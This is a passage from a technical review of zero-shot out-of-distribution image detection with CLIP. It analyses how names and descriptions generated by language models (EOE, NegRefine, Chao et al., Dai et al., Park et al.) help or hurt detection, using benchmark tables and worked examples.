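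Fine-grained lists are also harder for the language model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have any knowledge of the known classes if they are new or highly specialised. They suggest either asking the model first whether it understands the classes and using plain MCM if it doesn't, or describing the classes' visual features in the prompt. They report no test of either remedy. The first could fail if the model wrongly answers that it understands the classes, which may happen with an obscure species whose name looks familiar.

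### Why a lookalike name also fits the known class

A lookalike name helps detect near outliers because it resembles a known class, but this resemblance also makes it fit photos of the known class. A photo of a horse, for example, shows hooves, a mane and perhaps a grassy plain, which all fit the word "zebra" much better than the word "submarine".

Miller and colleagues found direct evidence of this side effect. They added names from WordNet that were related to ImageNet's classes, sharing a grandparent in WordNet's hierarchy but no parent. As the list grew, the models classified fewer known-class photos correctly, because some photos now matched an added name best. Rejection also got worse, but that result is less relevant to EOE, because Miller and colleagues treated the added names as further classes to choose from, whereas EOE treats a match with a generated name as a reason to reject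 the image.

As with the dog on the beach and the striped wallpaper, the penalty can cost a known-class photo more than an outlier that matches no generated name. With lookalike names, the same penalty can help against one outlier and hurt against another. Suppose GPT-3.5 has proposed "zebra" but nothing like a starfish. The similarities below are invented, and the scores use the earlier approximation $s_a - \beta s_b$ for photos with the same average similarity:

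| Photo | Best known name | Best generated name | Score, $\beta=0.25$ | Score, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (known) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.218 | 0.03 |
| Zebra (outlier) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.185 | −0.04 |
| Starfish (outlier) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.168 | 0.04 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, the horse scores highest, as it should. At $\beta = 1$, the zebra scores far below the horse, but the starfish scores higher than the horse. This is because the score at $\beta = 1$ is only the margin between the best known name and the best generated one, so a photo that fits nothing well can score higher than one that fits both names well.

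Cao and colleagues tested this margin as a separate score, and the results support the approximation. The margin's FPR95 was 75.65% on Textures and 44.90% on food, almost the same as EOE's 75.04% and 45.39% at $\beta = 1$.

The same problem shows in their results for the small ImageNet lists, again as FPR95 in percent:

| Generated names per class | $\beta$ | ImageNet-10 known | ImageNet-20 known | Average |
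|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | – | 5.00 | 17.40 | 11.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 7.40 | 9.40 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.73 | 10.20 | 11.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 60.63 | 33.40 | 47.02 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.20 | 13.93 | 9.07 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 15.47 | 9.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 32.60 | 30.00 | 31.30 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 3.63 | 16.20 | 9.92 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.97 | 15.60 | 8.78 |
| 10 | 1 | 18.37 | 30.67 | 24.52 |

With one name per class, increasing $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 raises the average from 8.40%, the best in the table, to 47.02%, the worst. AUROC changes much less, falling from 98.29% to 92.15%, which suggests that the penalty ruins the scores of a limited group of known-class photos but leaves most of the ranking intact.

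Longer lists of generated names make a strong penalty less harmful when ImageNet-10 provides the known classes. This fits the starfish example, because an outlier is more likely to match one of 100 names than one of ten. But longer lists hardly help with ImageNet-20, so a lack of names for the outliers can't be the whole explanation.

A stronger penalty works better on the fine-grained tests. Their average FPR95 is lowest at $\beta = 0.75$, where 500 names give 54.52%, compared with CLIPN's 56.05%. When all the images show birds and the list contains hundreds of bird names, every photo has a fairly close generated name, whether or not its species is known, so few outliers can benefit from matching no name. CLIPN's lead over EOE depends on the choice of $\beta$, but Cao and colleagues could identify the better value only by testing on the outliers.

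### Using the wrong prompt

When Cao and colleagues used the far prompt for all six near and fine-grained tests, it did better than the near prompt with ImageNet-20 as the known classes but worse than MCM on pets. The average FPR95 is 49.5% for MCM, 46.4% with the far prompt and 43.4% with the prompts written for each task. The far prompt therefore achieves about half the gain of the task-specific prompts, or almost nine tenths if pets are excluded. Even on pets, its AUROC of 88.21% is better than MCM's 84.88%, so its names improve the ranking overall but make the lowest-scoring known pets harder to separate from unfamiliar images.

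The improvement on ImageNet-20 probably reflects a problem with the near prompt. ImageNet-20 already contains many animals and vehicles, so lookalikes of one class can easily fit another. Cao and colleagues had to filter out generated names that were too similar to the known ones, a step they don't mention for ImageNet-10. Names from the far prompt should cause fewer such conflicts.

Names of unrelated things probably help CLIP tell one bird from another by changing the score, without identifying any outliers. At a temperature of 1, MCM ranks a photo by its best similarity minus its average similarity to the list. With 100 bird names on the list, a clear photo of a known bird also fits the other bird names well, which raises its average and reduces its advantage. After the far prompt adds 500 names of other things, five sixths of the names in the average fit all bird photos about equally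 badly, so the ranking moves closer to one based on the best similarity alone.

The results fit this explanation. MaxLogit, which ranks by raw similarity alone, has an FPR95 of 76.89% on birds, and EOE with the far prompt has 77.84%. Averaged over the four fine-grained tests, MaxLogit is slightly better, at 64.11% against 65.33%. A user who has a narrow list and doesn't know what kind of outlier to expect may do no better with far names than with MaxLogit, which doesn't need generated names.

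ANTS sets its weight from test images that have already arrived, so it doesn't require choosing a prompt. EOE performs badly enough on pets that users would want some warning, but they can't predict this from the class names alone.

### Choosing the settings without outliers

Even with the right prompt, the user still has to choose $\beta$ and the number of names. Cao and colleagues say that EOE beats MCM across very different numbers of names when $\beta$ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Their averages show one exception. On the near tests, one name per class at $\beta = 0.5$ gives 11.47%, slightly worse than MCM's 11.20%.

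The best settings for one set of known classes can be poor for another. With ImageNet-10 as the known classes, ten names per class at $\beta = 0.5$ gives the lowest FPR95, 1.97%. With ImageNet-20, the same settings give 15.60%, while the best result is 9.40%, from one name per class at $\beta = 0.25$. Those settings give 7.40% with ImageNet-10, worse than using no generated names. The two tests use the same 30 classes and the same prompt, and differ only in which classes are known.

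Knowing that the outliers are fine-grained isn't enough to choose $\beta$ either. With 500 names, results on pets keep improving up to $\beta = 1$, while food does best at 0.5 and is worse than MCM at 1 (an FPR95 of 45.39% against 43.38%). The number of names can also have irregular effects. At $\beta = 0.25$, food has an FPR95 of 38.36% with 100 names, 42.63% with 300 and 37.95% with 500. There is no obvious reason for 300 names to do worse than both 100 and 500, so the difference probably comes from which names GPT-3.5 happened to produce.

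Without any images, a small $\beta$ is the safer choice. Using 0.25 instead of 0.75 on the fine-grained tests raises FPR95 by 6 points, but EOE still beats MCM by 8 points. Using 0.75 instead of 0.25 on the near tests, with three names per class, raises EOE's FPR95 by 7.5 points to 16.62%, much worse than MCM's. A user can't rule out near outliers in advance, so the possible loss from a strong penalty matters more than the possible gain.

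Someone with photos of the known classes could do better by checking how often a generated name outscores the correct one, which would reveal when $\beta$ is too high. To estimate how many outliers the names catch, which this check wouldn't measure, the user could remove a few classes from the list, generate names from the rest, and treat photos of the removed classes as outliers. This would work best if future outliers resembled the removed classes, for example if the list contained only birds and the outliers were other bird species. For a mixed list, the estimate could easily mislead, since even swapping the roles of ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 changes which settings are best.

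## Generated names that already belong to a known class

A weak penalty limits the harm from lookalikes such as "zebra", but other generated names correctly describe a known class, and the detector then rejects photos it should accept.

Suppose "balloon" is a known class and the generated list includes "hot air balloon". A photo of a hot air balloon might have a similarity of 0.29 to "balloon" and 0.31 to "hot air balloon" (both invented). At a temperature of 0.01, the probability left for "balloon" is

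$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(0.31-0.29)/0.01}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} \approx 0.12$$

so the detector will almost certainly reject the photo. Without the extra name, "balloon" would probably have had nearly all the probability. CLIP has matched the photo to an accurate description, but the list treats that description as evidence against the known class.

### Synonyms, subtypes, broader terms and shared photos

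A generated name that overlaps with a known class can be a synonym, such as "kitty" for "cat", which fits the same photos. It can be a subtype, such as "hot air balloon" for "balloon", which fits only some of them. It can also be a broader term, which fits all of them and other things too, as "coffee" did when "espresso" was a known class in ZOC's tests. A similar problem arises when a photo shows two things and the generated name correctly describes the one that isn't a known class.

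*NegRefine* gives CLIP's similarities for four ImageNet photos that the dictionary method CSP wrongly rejected. The last column, calculated for this report, is the known name's probability in a softmax over only the two names, at a temperature of 0.01.

| Known name | Similarity | Dictionary name | Similarity | Known name's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daisy | 0.319 | blue-eyed african daisy | 0.348 | 5% |
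| beach | 0.275 | costa rica | 0.315 | 2% |
| bee | 0.302 | tickseed sunflower | 0.319 | 15% |
| necklace | 0.289 | pinnate-leaved item | 0.291 | 45% |

In the daisy example, the generated name is a subtype of the known class. Subtypes are especially harmful because CLIP tends to match a photo more strongly with a specific name than with a general one. Broader terms should usually do less damage, because the known name is then the more specific of the two.

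"Costa Rica" behaves like a subtype of "beach", although the photo wasn't taken there. CLIP's training data probably included many beach pictures whose captions mention Costa Rica. The bee is sitting on a flower, so both names are correct. The necklace is a single object, but it is shaped like a leaf, and CSP's list includes phrases that combine a WordNet adjective with a general noun such as "item".

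Deleting a synonym or subtype of a known class should do little harm, because whatever it names belongs to that class. But deleting "tickseed sunflower" would be a mistake, because a photo of the flower without the bee is a real outlier.

### How the damage hides in FPR95

FPR95 allows a detector to reject any 5% of the known-class images. For ImageNet's validation set, that is 2,500 of 50,000 photos, or every photo from 50 of the 1,000 classes. A detector could therefore reject every photo in the balloon class with almost no change in its FPR95.

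A known-class image is captured when a generated name fits it better than any known name does. As more images are captured, the threshold has to drop to keep 95% of the known-class images, and more outliers pass. In the following invented example, the scores of outliers and of uncaptured known-class images follow bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart, and captured images score below every outlier.

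| Known-class images captured | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 98.3 |
| 2% | 13.0 | 96.3 |
| 4% | 24.5 | 94.4 |
| 6% | 100.0 | 92.4 |

Between the last two rows, AUROC falls by two points and FPR95 rises by 75. When 6% of the known-class images are captured, the detector has to accept some of them to keep 95% of the known-class images. Every outlier scores higher than those captured images, so the detector accepts all the outliers too.

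This is probably why a rule that Cao and colleagues tested had an FPR95 of 100.00% on NINCO and on the food test. The rule gives the lowest score to any image whose best match is a generated name. The paper doesn't explain these figures, so this explanation is an inference from the formula.

The result on Textures supports this reading. The same rule had an FPR95 of 60.58% there, with the same ImageNet-1K known classes as in the NINCO test. The generated names must therefore have captured less than 5% of the ImageNet photos in the Textures test and more than 5% in the NINCO test. Textures is a far test, for which GPT-3.5 listed mostly landscapes. NINCO is a near test, so its list presumably contained lookalikes of the known classes. The results don't show how many of the captured photos matched a correct description and how many matched a lookalike.

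Some known and outlier classes overlap in the food benchmark itself. "Steak" is one of the 50 known dishes, and "filet mignon" is one of the 51 outliers. A language model that proposes "filet mignon" has followed its instructions and named a true outlier, but the name also fits some photos labelled "steak". The detector scores better for rejecting photos of filet mignon, even though a user would probably want it to accept them as steak.

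### Known classes in a published list

Cao and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 names they printed for ImageNet-1K overlap with the known classes. A new manual check of the list against ImageNet's classes finds these examples, among others:

| Known class | Generated names |
|---|---|
| balloon | Hot air balloon, Colorful hot air balloons |
| coral reef | Underwater coral reef, Vibrant coral reef, Tropical coral reef |
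| volcano | Majestic volcano eruption, Volcanic eruption, Majestic volcanic crater |
| beach (officially "seashore") | Summer beach, Golden sunset beach, Sandy beach paradise |
| valley | Lush green valley |

GPT-3.5 produced these names even though it had the full list of classes. Other generated names are likely to describe some photos of a known class. "Desert oasis with camels" fits some pictures of the class "Arabian camel", and "Vibrant butterfly garden" could fit pictures from several butterfly classes.

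The five classes in the table together have 250 validation photos, or 0.5% of the total. Losing all of them would hardly affect the benchmark, which may be why nobody had to fix the list. Losing these classes would matter a great deal, though, to someone who built a classifier for holiday photos.

EOE probably still accepts many of these photos at its usual settings. Under the earlier approximation, an image's score drops by $\beta$ times its similarity to the best-matching generated name. If that similarity is 0.31 instead of a more typical 0.20, the balloon photo loses an extra 0.03 at $\beta = 0.25$. At $\beta = 1$ it loses an extra 0.11, which could easily put it below an outlier that matches no generated name. A low temperature has a similar effect, as in the first example.

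### Matching strings and comparing vectors

The simplest remedy is string matching, which deletes a generated name if it is identical to a known one. EOE does this, but it removes none of the names in the table because GPT-3.5 had added a word to each or changed its form. A looser rule could delete every name that contains a known name. It would remove "hot air balloon" but miss "volcanic eruption" and "kitty", and if "horse" were a known class, it would wrongly delete "sea horse".

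Comparing the names' vectors can catch synonyms with different spellings. Cao and colleagues used such a filter only for ImageNet-20, removing every generated name whose cosine similarity to a known name was above 85%. A user with no photos of the known classes would have trouble telling which lists need the filter.

The filter doesn't seem to remove the whole problem. With the outlier penalty switched off ($\beta = 0$), FPR95 on this test rises from 14.07% with one generated name per class to 16.40% with three and 19.27% with ten, compared with 17.40% for MCM. If the extra names mainly matched outliers, longer lists should have helped. With ImageNet-10, adding names makes little difference (6.43%, 6.50% and 6.10%).

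A similarity cut-off also can't distinguish a synonym of a known class name from the name of something that looks similar. If "cat" is a known class, the filter should remove "kitty" and keep "tiger", but both are close to "cat". CSP's distance rule keeps the 15% of words least similar to the known names, and these included "costa rica" and "blue-eyed african daisy".

Generating lookalikes for only some of the known classes, as Zhu and colleagues do, reduces the opportunities for overlap but doesn't detect it.

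### Keeping the least similar lookalikes

*Enriching Category Representations with LLMs Towards Robust Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Chao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed cut-off with a ranking. The method prompts the language model LLaMA-3-8B for classes that resemble each known class in size, pattern or environment. It then uses CLIP's text encoder to compare these names with the known class's name, and keeps the three least similar. For "cat", this should keep names like "tiger" and "leopard" and drop "kitty" and "kitten".

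LLaMA next writes a short description of each known class and of what distinguishes each lookalike from it. CLIP compares the image with sentences that combine a name and its description. If any of the three lookalikes fits at least as well as the known class $i$, the method reduces that class's similarity by a fifth:

$$\hat{s}_i = \begin{cases} 0.8\,s_i & \text{if } s_i \le \max_j s_{ij} \\ s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

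Here $s_{ij}$ is the image's similarity to the $j$th lookalike of class $i$. The final score is MCM, computed from the adjusted similarities. Chao and colleagues also tried reducing the similarity to zero, which is similar to EOE's rule, but this rejected too many known-class images. Factors between 0.7 and 0.9 all worked well.

Unlike EOE's, this design limits the damage from a bad name, because each lookalike competes only with the class it was generated for. If LLaMA proposes "hot air balloon" as a lookalike of "parachute", a balloon photo may lose some of its similarity to "parachute", but its similarity to "balloon" doesn't change. In EOE, all the names share one softmax, so a bad name can lower the score of any class.

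These are the reported FPR95 figures in percent:

| Known classes | Outliers | MCM | EOE | NegLabel | Chao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.10 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 12.91 | 13.93 | 4.60 | 1.40 |
| ImageNet-1K | Four far sets, average | 43.93 | 30.09 | 25.40 | 23.19 |

The improvement over EOE is especially large with ImageNet-20, the list for which Cao and colleagues needed their similarity filter. The descriptions contribute less than the rest of the method. Without them, FPR95 on that test is 3.20%, still far below EOE's. Descriptions of features that the known class and the lookalike share raise it to 8.00%. In the paper's example, a deer photo's similarity to a "sheep" sentence is 0.249 when the description covers shared features such as a long neck, but 0.194 when it covers features specific to sheep, such as white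 wool.

The evidence for the filter itself is weaker, because Chao and colleagues never tested the method without it. They varied the number of lookalikes kept per class, and a larger number lets in names closer to the known one. Average FPR95 over three tests was 2.92% with one lookalike, 2.20% with three and 2.74% with five. They attribute the rise after three to names such as "kitten". But the paper also reports averages of 2.27% and 2.50% for what should be the same method with three lookalikes, so the half-point rise is weak evidence.

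Ranking also means that if LLaMA returns only three names, the method keeps them all, however bad they are. If it returns five good lookalikes, the method drops the two closest, which may be the most useful. An overlapping name that gets through also causes a problem at the next step, where LLaMA has to explain what distinguishes a hot air balloon from a balloon. A truthful answer, such as a basket and a burner, would fit many balloon photos even better than the name alone. The photo's similarity to "balloon" would then fall from 0.29 to 0.23, which is more typical of an outlier.

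### Asking a language model about each name

NegRefine uses a language model to remove names instead of proposing them. It starts with CSP's dictionary list and asks Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, whether each word is a proper noun. If so, it deletes the word. Otherwise, it finds the ten known names most similar to the word, asks separately whether the word is a subcategory of each one, and deletes the word if any answer is yes.

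The list has about 8,500 words, so checking it could take up to 76,000 questions, but a user has to ask them only once. Qwen removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subtypes of known classes, including "morchella" (a subtype of "mushroom") and "tandoor" (a subtype of "stove"). Three other language models gave nearly the same results.

Deleting names can't help with the bee on the flower, so NegRefine adds a second score. It takes the five known names and the five dictionary names that fit the image best and joins them into 25 texts such as "bee and tickseed sunflower". If the known name really describes part of the picture, the joint text should fit much better than the dictionary name alone. The added score is

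$$S_{\text{MM}} = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{s_{i+j}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i+j}/\tau} + e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_{i+j}$ is the similarity to the joint text and $s_j$ the similarity to the dictionary name alone. The final score is CSP's usual score plus twice $S_{\text{MM}}$.

For the bee photo, the joint text raises the similarity from 0.319 to 0.344, giving a value of 0.92. For one NINCO outlier, the increase is 0.016, giving 0.83. The final score can reach 3 and the paper's threshold is 2.85, so this outlier falls short even if the rest of its score is perfect. The bee's score would reach 2.85 at best with this pair of names, so it probably needs a higher value from one of the other 24 pairs. The margins are narrow because joint texts tend to raise the similarity for outliers somewhat too.

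The paper tests both parts with ImageNet-1K as the known classes. "Clean" is a set of 2,715 outliers that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Version | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 1.54 | 28.94 | 38.75 | 68.65 | 34.47 |
| With the filter | 1.28 | 24.93 | 35.37 | 65.93 | 31.88 |
| With the joint texts | 1.74 | 26.23 | 35.26 | 63.57 | 31.70 |
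| With both | 1.47 | 23.85 | 33.18 | 61.96 | 30.12 |

Each part reduces average FPR95 by nearly three points, and together they reduce it by 4.35. These reductions are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was 0.41 points on NINCO for the full method. These outlier sets also contain few mislabelled images, so the gains don't come from rejecting photos of known classes.

With the joint texts already in use, removing subtypes improves the average by 0.88 points and removing proper nouns improves it by 0.61. There are far fewer subtypes than proper nouns, so the gain per deleted name is about eight times as large for subtypes. This fits the idea that a few badly overlapping names cause a large share of the performance loss.

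### What a strict filter removes

NegRefine is designed for dictionary names, and its questions would need changing for generated ones because they don't cover synonyms or broader terms. CSP's distance rule has probably already removed most of those from the dictionary names, but a language model's list hasn't been filtered this way. "Kitty" isn't obviously a subcategory of "cat", so NegRefine could keep it.

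The question about proper nouns could do harm if the known classes are 98 car models, because the names of other models are all proper nouns and would be deleted. *NegRefine* argues that deleting proper nouns is safe because a more general word, such as "island" for "tobago", will still catch the outlier, but here the general word "car" fits every photo.

Even asking whether a name is a subtype of a known class can remove useful names. Qwen classed "calendula" as a kind of daisy, but many gardeners would call it a marigold. WordNet puts "african daisy" beside "daisy" rather than under it, which the paper treats as a flaw in WordNet. If "daisy" in the user's list means only the common daisy, both plants are near outliers, and the filter has deleted the names that would help CLIP reject them. A language model could likewise class "zebra" as a kind of "horse".

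*NegRefine* also reports what happens when CSP's distance rule keeps more of the words close to the known classes. These FPR95 figures, in percent, show one side of the trade-off on the iNaturalist plants and the other on NINCO:

| Share of words kept | CSP, plants | CSP, NINCO | NegRefine, plants | NegRefine, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.54 | 68.65 | 1.47 | 61.96 |
| 50% | 3.35 | 66.54 | 3.47 | 60.21 |
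| 100% | 5.85 | 65.28 | 6.20 | 61.77 |

Without any distance rule, CSP accepts almost four times as many plants, but it accepts the near outliers in NINCO at a rate 3.4 points lower. Its average over all four sets improves slightly, from 34.47% to 33.49%. Overlapping words evidently do limited harm in a list of this length, perhaps because each one competes with the known names in only one of many groups. A single bad name has more influence in a short list without groups.

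NegRefine's average lead over CSP shrinks from 4.35 points to 1.33 when the list includes every word, although one would expect a filter for overlapping names to help more when there are more of them. The lead may shrink because many of the added words are synonyms and broader terms, which NegRefine's questions don't cover.

The trade-off should be sharper for generated names, because a near prompt is designed to produce names close to the known classes. A filter based only on similarity may remove "zebra" if it is strict enough to remove every synonym of "horse". Asking the language model separately whether a name is a synonym of a known class and whether it is a subtype would avoid some of these losses, provided the model interprets the class names as the user intended.

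## Generated names that are invented, too broad or repeated

A list with no overlapping names can still contain poor ones. The language model may invent a name, use a term so broad that it fits many known classes, or repeat a name. The harm depends largely on the scoring formula.

### What each fault does to the score

An invented name usually has no effect. A nonsense name will rarely have a high similarity to an image, so at a low temperature it gets almost no probability, like any other irrelevant name. Its only drawback is that it takes a place on the list that a useful name could have had.

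Invented names often consist of real words. A made-up species called "silver-crested gull" would probably match photos of real gulls, and would then have much the same effect as the broad name "gull".

A broad name fits known-class images and outliers alike. One of the names that GPT-3.5 generated for ImageNet-1K is "Safari wildlife". Zebras are among the 1,000 known classes and giraffes aren't, but the name suits both. Here are some invented similarities, with the probability left for the best known name at a temperature of 0.01:

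| Photo | Best known name | "Safari wildlife" | Known name's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, close up | 0.31 | 0.25 | 99.8% |
| Zebra, far away | 0.24 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Giraffe (outlier) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

The broad name separates the giraffe from the clear zebra but puts the distant zebra below both. Because it fits all three photos equally well, the last column depends only on how well the best known name fits. A broad name makes the ranking more like MaxLogit's, which could help against far outliers on a short, narrow list such as pet breeds but could hurt on ImageNet-1K. In the EOE score at a temperature of 1, a broad name has little effect because the penalty subtracts nearly the same amount from every image's score.

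Repeating a name matters when the score adds up probabilities. If a list contains $r$ copies of a name, the best known name keeps about

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1 + r\,e^{(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{best}})/\tau}}$$

which is what one copy would leave if its similarity were higher by $\tau \ln r$. At a temperature of 0.01, five copies are worth an extra 0.016, enough to change many close decisions. A score that compares only the best known similarity with the best generated one doesn't change at all. The EOE score is in between, because its penalty uses only the largest generated probability but all the copies still count in the denominator.

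### False descriptions of known classes

The best evidence on invention comes from descriptions of the known classes rather than names for outliers. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023) asked the language model text-davinci-003 for visual features that distinguish each known class. For a black swan, these might be a long neck, webbed feet and black feathers. They then compared images with sentences that combine the class name and a feature.

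The descriptions made CLIP better at choosing among the known classes but usually worse at rejecting outliers. FPR95 in this table is the average over the four far sets:

| Known classes | Accuracy, names only (%) | Accuracy, with descriptions (%) | FPR95, names only (%) | FPR95, with descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 64.05 | 68.03 | 42.74 | 48.99 |
| 200 bird species | 56.35 | 57.75 | 7.09 | 4.72 |
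| 196 car models | 61.56 | 63.26 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 101 dishes | 85.61 | 88.50 | 1.86 | 3.86 |
| 37 pet breeds | 81.88 | 86.92 | 1.70 | 3.52 |

Dai and colleagues blame hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently, such as that a hen has a "featherless head". They also show that adding the descriptions increases the similarity of outliers to the known classes, which would make them harder to reject.

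Descriptions that are true but vague could also have this effect. The features listed for a goldfish include "a small mouth" and "small, black eyes", which fit many animals. The bird result is also some evidence that hallucination isn't the whole explanation. A language model presumably makes more mistakes about obscure birds than about pizza, yet the bird list is the only one where the descriptions reduced FPR95.

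### Trusting answers that agree

To decide which descriptions to use, Dai and colleagues check whether the language model gives consistent answers. The check has three stages:

1. They ask for several sets of descriptions of each known class, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
2. For each set, CLIP finds the 50 best-matching photographs in a collection of 50,000 unlabelled ones. Two sets agree if the cosine similarity between their selections is at least 0.9, which means that they share at least 45 of the 50 photographs. The standard version also requires the average text vectors to be very similar. Sets that agree form a group.
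3. The confidence for a class is the share of its sets that belong to the largest group. If it is at least 0.5, the detector uses the descriptions. Otherwise, it uses only the class name.

Comparing photographs instead of wording means that two differently worded lists can still agree if they describe the same animal.

The full system also runs an object detector to find things such as a mirror or a sink in the image, then compares their names with the descriptions. The next table shows the effects of these parts separately, with FPR95 in percent and ImageNet-1K as the known classes.

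| Version | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 |
| Descriptions, unchecked | 41.23 | 44.12 | 49.74 | 60.89 | 48.99 |
| Descriptions, checked | 23.67 | 37.19 | 43.97 | 56.97 | 40.45 |
| Objects only | 30.19 | 37.39 | 43.63 | 57.30 | 42.13 |
| Objects and unchecked descriptions | 48.30 | 41.17 | 45.08 | 56.91 | 47.87 |
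| Objects and checked descriptions | 22.88 | 34.29 | 41.63 | 52.02 | 37.71 |

The check improves the average by 8.5 points without the object detector and by 10.2 points with it. Most of this gain makes up for the harm done by unchecked descriptions. Without the detector, checked descriptions beat MCM by only 2.3 points, and nearly all of that lead comes from the iNaturalist plants.

The check also helps on harder tests, lowering the full system's average FPR95 from 7.44% to 6.00% across the two small ImageNet lists and a third test with misleading backgrounds. MCM averages 7.93% on the same tests.

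Answers that agree can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The check also needs a suitable collection of photographs. Dai and colleagues drew theirs from ImageNet's training set, so it included pictures of the known classes, although the method didn't use their labels. Smaller and less varied collections gave worse results.

The same check would suit outlier names less well. There are a limited number of correct ways to describe a hen, but "zebra" and "submarine" can both be useful names for outliers. If one answer contains "zebra" and another contains "submarine", the disagreement is a reason to keep both.

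### Asking the model what it knows

Invention should be most common when the known classes are new or highly specialised. For such classes, Cao and colleagues suggested asking the model first whether it understands them and otherwise falling back on MCM, but they didn't test this. Dai and colleagues tried something similar when they compared their check with other ways of deciding which descriptions to trust:

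| How the system decides | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Uses every description | 47.87 |
| Agreement between answers, judged by how often the commonest one appears | 41.64 |
| Asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct | 40.83 |
| Uses the probability the model gave to the words it wrote | 40.81 |
| Agreement between answers, judged by the photographs they select | 37.71 |

Asking the model gives about 70% of the improvement that the photograph check gives. This is mildly encouraging for the remedy Cao and colleagues propose, since the model can evidently detect some of its own errors. But most ImageNet classes are familiar, and judging a particular description is easier than judging whether one understands an obscure class.

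Dai and colleagues drop the descriptions of one class at a time, whereas the EOE remedy discards the generated names for all the classes at once. EOE's near prompt requests names separately for each class, so a user could skip only the classes that the model doesn't recognise. This wouldn't work with the far or fine-grained prompts, which produce one list for all the classes.

### Repeats in a published list

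Cao and colleagues print the far-prompt names that GPT-3.5 generated for ImageNet-1K. Few of them appear to be invented, and repetition is a much bigger problem. The clearest invented name is "Milky Way galaxy cluster", since the Milky Way is a single galaxy, but CLIP would probably still match that name to photos of the night sky.

The list nominally has 300 names, but a manual count gives 291 entries, 171 of them distinct. Five entries each join two names with a dash, such as "Desert oasis with camels- Lavender field". Splitting these gives 296 names, 172 of them distinct.

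The stray dashes probably mark where one answer from GPT-3.5 ended and the next began. They divide the list into six batches of about 50, the number of names that the printed example of the far prompt asks for. This is how many names in each batch hadn't already appeared:

| Batch | Names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 |
| 3 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 | 49 | 30 |
| 5 | 49 | 0 |
| 6 | 49 | 0 |

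The last three batches are identical. Cao and colleagues set the language model's temperature to 0, which makes it nearly always give the same answer to the same text, so a loop like this isn't surprising. Of their three prompts, only the fine-grained one forbids repetition. They describe deleting names that match a known class, but don't mention deleting repeats.

This makes the comparison of list lengths hard to interpret. If the 100-name list resembled the first two batches, it had about 94 different names, and the 300-name list had less than twice as many. The small improvement from 100 to 300 names therefore understates the improvement that adding 200 names that were all new might bring.

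The repeats probably had little direct effect on EOE's results. At a temperature of 1, they matter mainly because they change an image's average similarity to all the names. If a landscape photo's similarity to the generated names is on average 0.05 higher than to the 1,000 known names, the 124 repeats raise its overall average by only about 0.004. They may even help slightly on this benchmark, since most of the outliers are plants and landscapes.

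Repeated names could greatly reduce a known class's probability when probabilities are summed and the temperature is 0.01. For example, "balloon" is a known class, and "colorful hot air balloons" appears five times among the generated names. If the longer name fits a balloon photo as well as "hot air balloon" did in the earlier example, one copy leaves "balloon" with 12% of the probability and five copies leave it with less than 3%.

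Deleting exact repeats is easy but leaves many names that are nearly the same. Twelve contain the word "sunset", and six describe thunderstorms. Clustering the names' vectors, as Ding and Pang did with dictionary nouns, would catch many of these near-repeats.

The list also contains broad names. Twenty names, all from the first batch, are single words, and some of these, such as "Forest", "Cloud" and "Countryside", fit the backgrounds of many known-class photos. The later names are longer but often no more specific. Twenty-four of the 172 begin with "Vibrant", "Serene" or "Majestic", and "Majestic waterfall view" describes nearly the same images as "Waterfall".

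### Words, descriptions and captions

Park, Mok and colleagues (2023), in *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection*, compared outlier texts of different lengths. Their method isn't zero-shot. They trained a classifier on CLIP's vectors for labelled photographs of the known classes, and used the texts as examples of what it shouldn't recognise. The training loss is

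$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{outlier}}$$

where the first term rewards correct labels for the photographs and the second rewards spreading the probability evenly over all the known classes when the input is an outlier text. The texts aren't used after training. They came from three sources:

- **Words.** ZOC's decoder proposed words for photos of the known classes. Park and colleagues ranked the words by similarity to the photos, skipped roughly the top 30, kept the next 25 and deleted class names.
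- **Descriptions.** GPT-3 described what each known class looks like, and the researchers removed the class name. They applied no further filter.
- **Captions.** The captioner BLIP-2 described photos of the known classes. A distance measure then selected 15% of the captions, to remove those that were too close to the known classes. (Read literally, the printed formula keeps the closest captions instead, which may be a sign error.)

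These descriptions are the same kind of text that Dai and colleagues used as evidence *for* a known class, except that they omit the class name. Even a long, accurate description can be too broad without it. "Light-colored fur with dark points on the face, ears, legs, and tail" is a fair description of a Siamese cat, but without the word "cat", CLIP matches it to pictures that look quite different.

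The results are FPR95 in percent. The first column is the average over the four far sets.

| Outlier examples in training | ImageNet-1K, far | ImageNet-10 known, ImageNet-20 outliers | ImageNet-20 known, ImageNet-10 outliers | 100 bird species, 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 73.80 | 93.20 | 89.80 | 87.20 |
| Words | 59.57 | 4.60 | 9.00 | 80.34 |
| Descriptions | 61.58 | 3.60 | 7.20 | 82.56 |
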